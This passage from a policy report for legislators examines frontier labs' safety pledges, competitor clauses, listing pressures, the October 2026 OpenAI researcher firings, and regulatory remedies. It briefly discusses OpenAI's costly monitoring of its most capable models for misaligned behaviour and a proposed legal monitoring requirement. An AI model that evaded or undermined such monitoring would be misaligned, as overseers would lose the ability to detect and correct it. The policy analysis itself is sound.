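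Appendix A lists the circumstances in which Anthropic would do more. Its two strongest commitments apply to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as able to bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. If Anthropic clearly leads the field with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their safeguards and delay until it has. It also promises "a significant effort" to match any single safeguard that works better than its own and costs no more, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

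Anthropic has made no firm promise to delay when several labs are close together and one of them is careless. It argues that a pause by one company would do little good in that case, because the least careful developers would set the pace. But this is also when a legislator would most want a lab to stop.

In April, Anthropic added a sentence to its policy stating that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and that sentence is still in version 3.4, from July. Anthropic also changed the threshold for a highly capable model in April and again in July. Under the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research doesn't count as highly capable if other things slow progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. There's a reasonable argument for this rule, but the promise to delay depends on a definition that Anthropic can change.

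OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes when the company could lower its safeguards, whereas Anthropic says when it would raise its own to match competitors. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer". OpenAI's chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

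Clauses like these are common. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published safety policies compared a model's risks with those of competitors' models, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Williams and colleagues doubt that a lab can know how well another company has protected its model. They also point out that some harms grow with the number of people using poorly protected models, so a second careless lab makes things worse. If every lab accepts small increases in risk because others have, the increases can add up without anybody deciding that the total is acceptable.

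People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have got a different impression. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan defended the change in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

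Karnofsky is right about the wording of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version widened the exception. But Anthropic benefited from a reputation for having bound itself, and Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company failed to correct that impression. They still prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They add that if competition stops Anthropic from pausing, by its own logic it should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since published a federal plan and given Public First Action another $20 million, although the plan made the power to block models optional.

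OpenAI's safety framework required it to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, paused work on the model and announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The pause counts in OpenAI's favour, but OpenAI was free to change the rule that bound it.

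State law probably doesn't fill this gap. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the plan it publishes under that law, but both companies keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond them. California would therefore struggle to fine either company for ignoring its competitor clause. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that Anthropic's rewrite shows a kind of failure that current laws can't address.

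If Anthropic decides to go ahead despite a high industry-wide risk, partly because competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its policy requires its next risk report to describe what the company did to encourage regulation. Outsiders can check that account against the company's lobbying reports and its letters on bills.

### Signs of dependable support, and how a lab could fake them

Support is more dependable when the rule applies now and costs the lab money. OpenAI's new monitoring system is an example of a large cost. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. A lab that spent $5 billion a year on such work would pay about $1 billion for the monitoring, fifty times the $20 million cost of complying with a law assumed in the earlier worked example. But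 no law requires the system, so OpenAI can drop it whenever it likes.

A lab can imitate this kind of support by backing a rule it already obeys, or one that takes effect only once an agency has enough expertise. It can also gain from asking for a law after paying for a safeguard itself. In September, Lehane called for a requirement that labs developing the most capable models monitor them for misaligned behaviour. The request fits either of the two payoff tables, because the requirement would make OpenAI's own safeguard harder to abandon but would also impose similar costs on competitors that hadn't yet paid them.

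Accepting outside enforcement is harder, because the lab gives up the final decision. A lab usually fakes it by accepting an enforcer with little money, a trivial fine, or an evaluator that the lab picks and can withhold information from. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand a review and must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. These rules are improvements, but Anthropic's board can change them after consulting the trust. A legislator should ask who could stop the lab if its chief executive disagreed.

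The timing of an endorsement is easy to check, but a lab can manipulate it fairly easily. It can praise a strict bill that has no chance of passing, or wait until its lobbyists have privately counted enough votes. It can also endorse a bill publicly while asking the sponsor to remove the expensive parts. Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but he didn't name a bill. OpenAI would have committed itself to much more by giving a bill number and a date, especially if it had also lobbied undecided members.

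It takes time to find out whether a lab will keep its position when competitors or investors object. A company can support a bill in its own name and let its trade association oppose it. It may also keep a position only because it is profitable, as Anthropic might with chip export controls. And a lab that changes its mind because of new evidence can look like one that gave in to an investor. It is easier to tell the two apart if the lab has said beforehand what would make it reconsider.

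### Stock market listings and control of the companies

Anthropic's investors can't outvote its founders, so the pressure from its November 2026 listing will mostly come other than through shareholder votes. Employees who own shares can lose money when a rule delays a product. Mowshowitz also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. A law that delayed a model by three months would hurt the company more while it had such large payments to make.

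Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to competitors if the plan fails. A month later, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would limit how fast AI can improve AI. This is consistent with the first payoff table, in which a lab races while asking for a rule against racing. With that plan, Anthropic will also have a strong business reason to want the limit set high. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors in a prospectus, so legislators should compare what labs say about regulation in prospectuses with what they say in essays and testimony.

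Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh investors' financial interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people it affects, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The law allows them to give up profit for safety but rarely requires it. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as leaving Anthropic "wiggle room".

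The listing does make the public-benefit duty slightly easier to enforce. Under Delaware law, a member of the public can't sue a company for neglecting this duty, but a shareholder with a 2% stake can. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be worth $30 billion, so going public has greatly reduced the stake needed to sue. Winning would still be difficult, because courts give directors wide freedom to balance the different interests.

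The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide a stronger check. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the directors. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust takes control only after enough founders leave. He considers it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. For now, Anthropic's support for regulation depends mainly on what its founders believe. This protects that support from a hostile shareholder vote, but not from the founders changing their minds.

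OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more direct power, because it appoints the company's entire board and will still do so after a listing unless OpenAI changes its structure. In 2025 OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this is stricter than the balancing that Anthropic's legal form allows. But when the agreement took effect, the foundation's board and the company's board had nearly the same members, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. It's also unclear whether lobbying against a safety bill would count as a safety question.

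OpenAI's preparations for a listing have already led to one dispute about safety staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Investors will want a simpler company with fewer delays, so the number and authority of OpenAI's safety staff are worth following through 2027.

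### The October firings

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

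The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A lab has to stop employees from revealing details that would help someone steal or misuse a model, and a researcher can break a rule meant to prevent this while doing useful work with an evaluator. To judge how far each account is true, outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things.

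The firings matter for regulation even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers. Its June plan depends on auditors and assessors, who will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them. Employees also pressure a lab about its politics, as they did over Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future, and they will do this less if they are afraid.

Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns, and to protect people who report violations of its policy. Those promises are also voluntary. In July, it stopped guaranteeing access to unredacted risk reports for all staff with ordinary clearance, and instead promised it to at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information had become too sensitive to share widely, but fewer people will now be able to notice if the public version is misleading.

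### Remedies that don't depend on trusting the labs

A law could settle part of the METR dispute in advance. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who report to a private evaluator. Legislators could add approved evaluators and require them to keep the reports confidential. The labs would reasonably object that each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak, and that employees are sometimes mistaken. Even a good law can't always help a researcher whose employer also has a legitimate reason to fire them.

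Publishing the amendments that companies request would help with the most common problem in the record on state bills. If New York had required this, people could read what OpenAI asked Governor Hochul to change in the RAISE Act instead of choosing between Nathan Calvin's account and Chris Lehane's. A legislature could probably use its own rules to require members to post any wording they receive from a lobbyist. Companies might then make requests by phone or through a trade association, so the rule would have to cover spoken requests and require disclosure of the association's members. Some legislators would also worry about losing frank technical advice, though they could keep security details private.

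Legislators who had their own experts would depend less on the labs' advice. Congress had such experts in its Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Fifty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, less than the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. But most people who understand frontier models work for the labs, own shares in them or hope to work there later. Congress could require its experts to sell their shares and wait before joining a lab, though that would leave a smaller group to recruit from. The experts would also need access to models, which the labs can refuse unless a law requires it.

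Donor disclosure would deal with the secrecy around both political networks. Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules for groups that pay for elections. To help voters, the rules would have to reveal, before the vote, who funds nonprofits such as Public First Action. Opponents argue that publicity exposes donors to harassment, and the Supreme Court has taken that concern seriously. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. Disclosure rules for election spending are less vulnerable to that argument, because the Court has generally upheld them. But donors could still move their money into issue adverts that the rules don't cover, and knowing that Brockman gave $25 million doesn't settle whether he spoke for OpenAI.

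Campaign Legal Center would go further and end unlimited election spending, which it considers the root of the problem. That would have stopped the super PACs on both sides, including those that supported Alex Bores. It would not have limited the labs' lobbying, so companies with experienced lobbyists might gain an advantage over groups that rely on adverts. Critics say that spending limits protect incumbents, who are already well known, and restrict political speech. The Supreme Court accepted the speech argument in *Citizens United* in 2010, so unlimited spending will continue until the Court reverses itself or the country amends the Constitution. Congress could meanwhile tighten the rules that keep super PACs independent of candidates, but the Federal Election Commission would need enough commissioners to enforce them.
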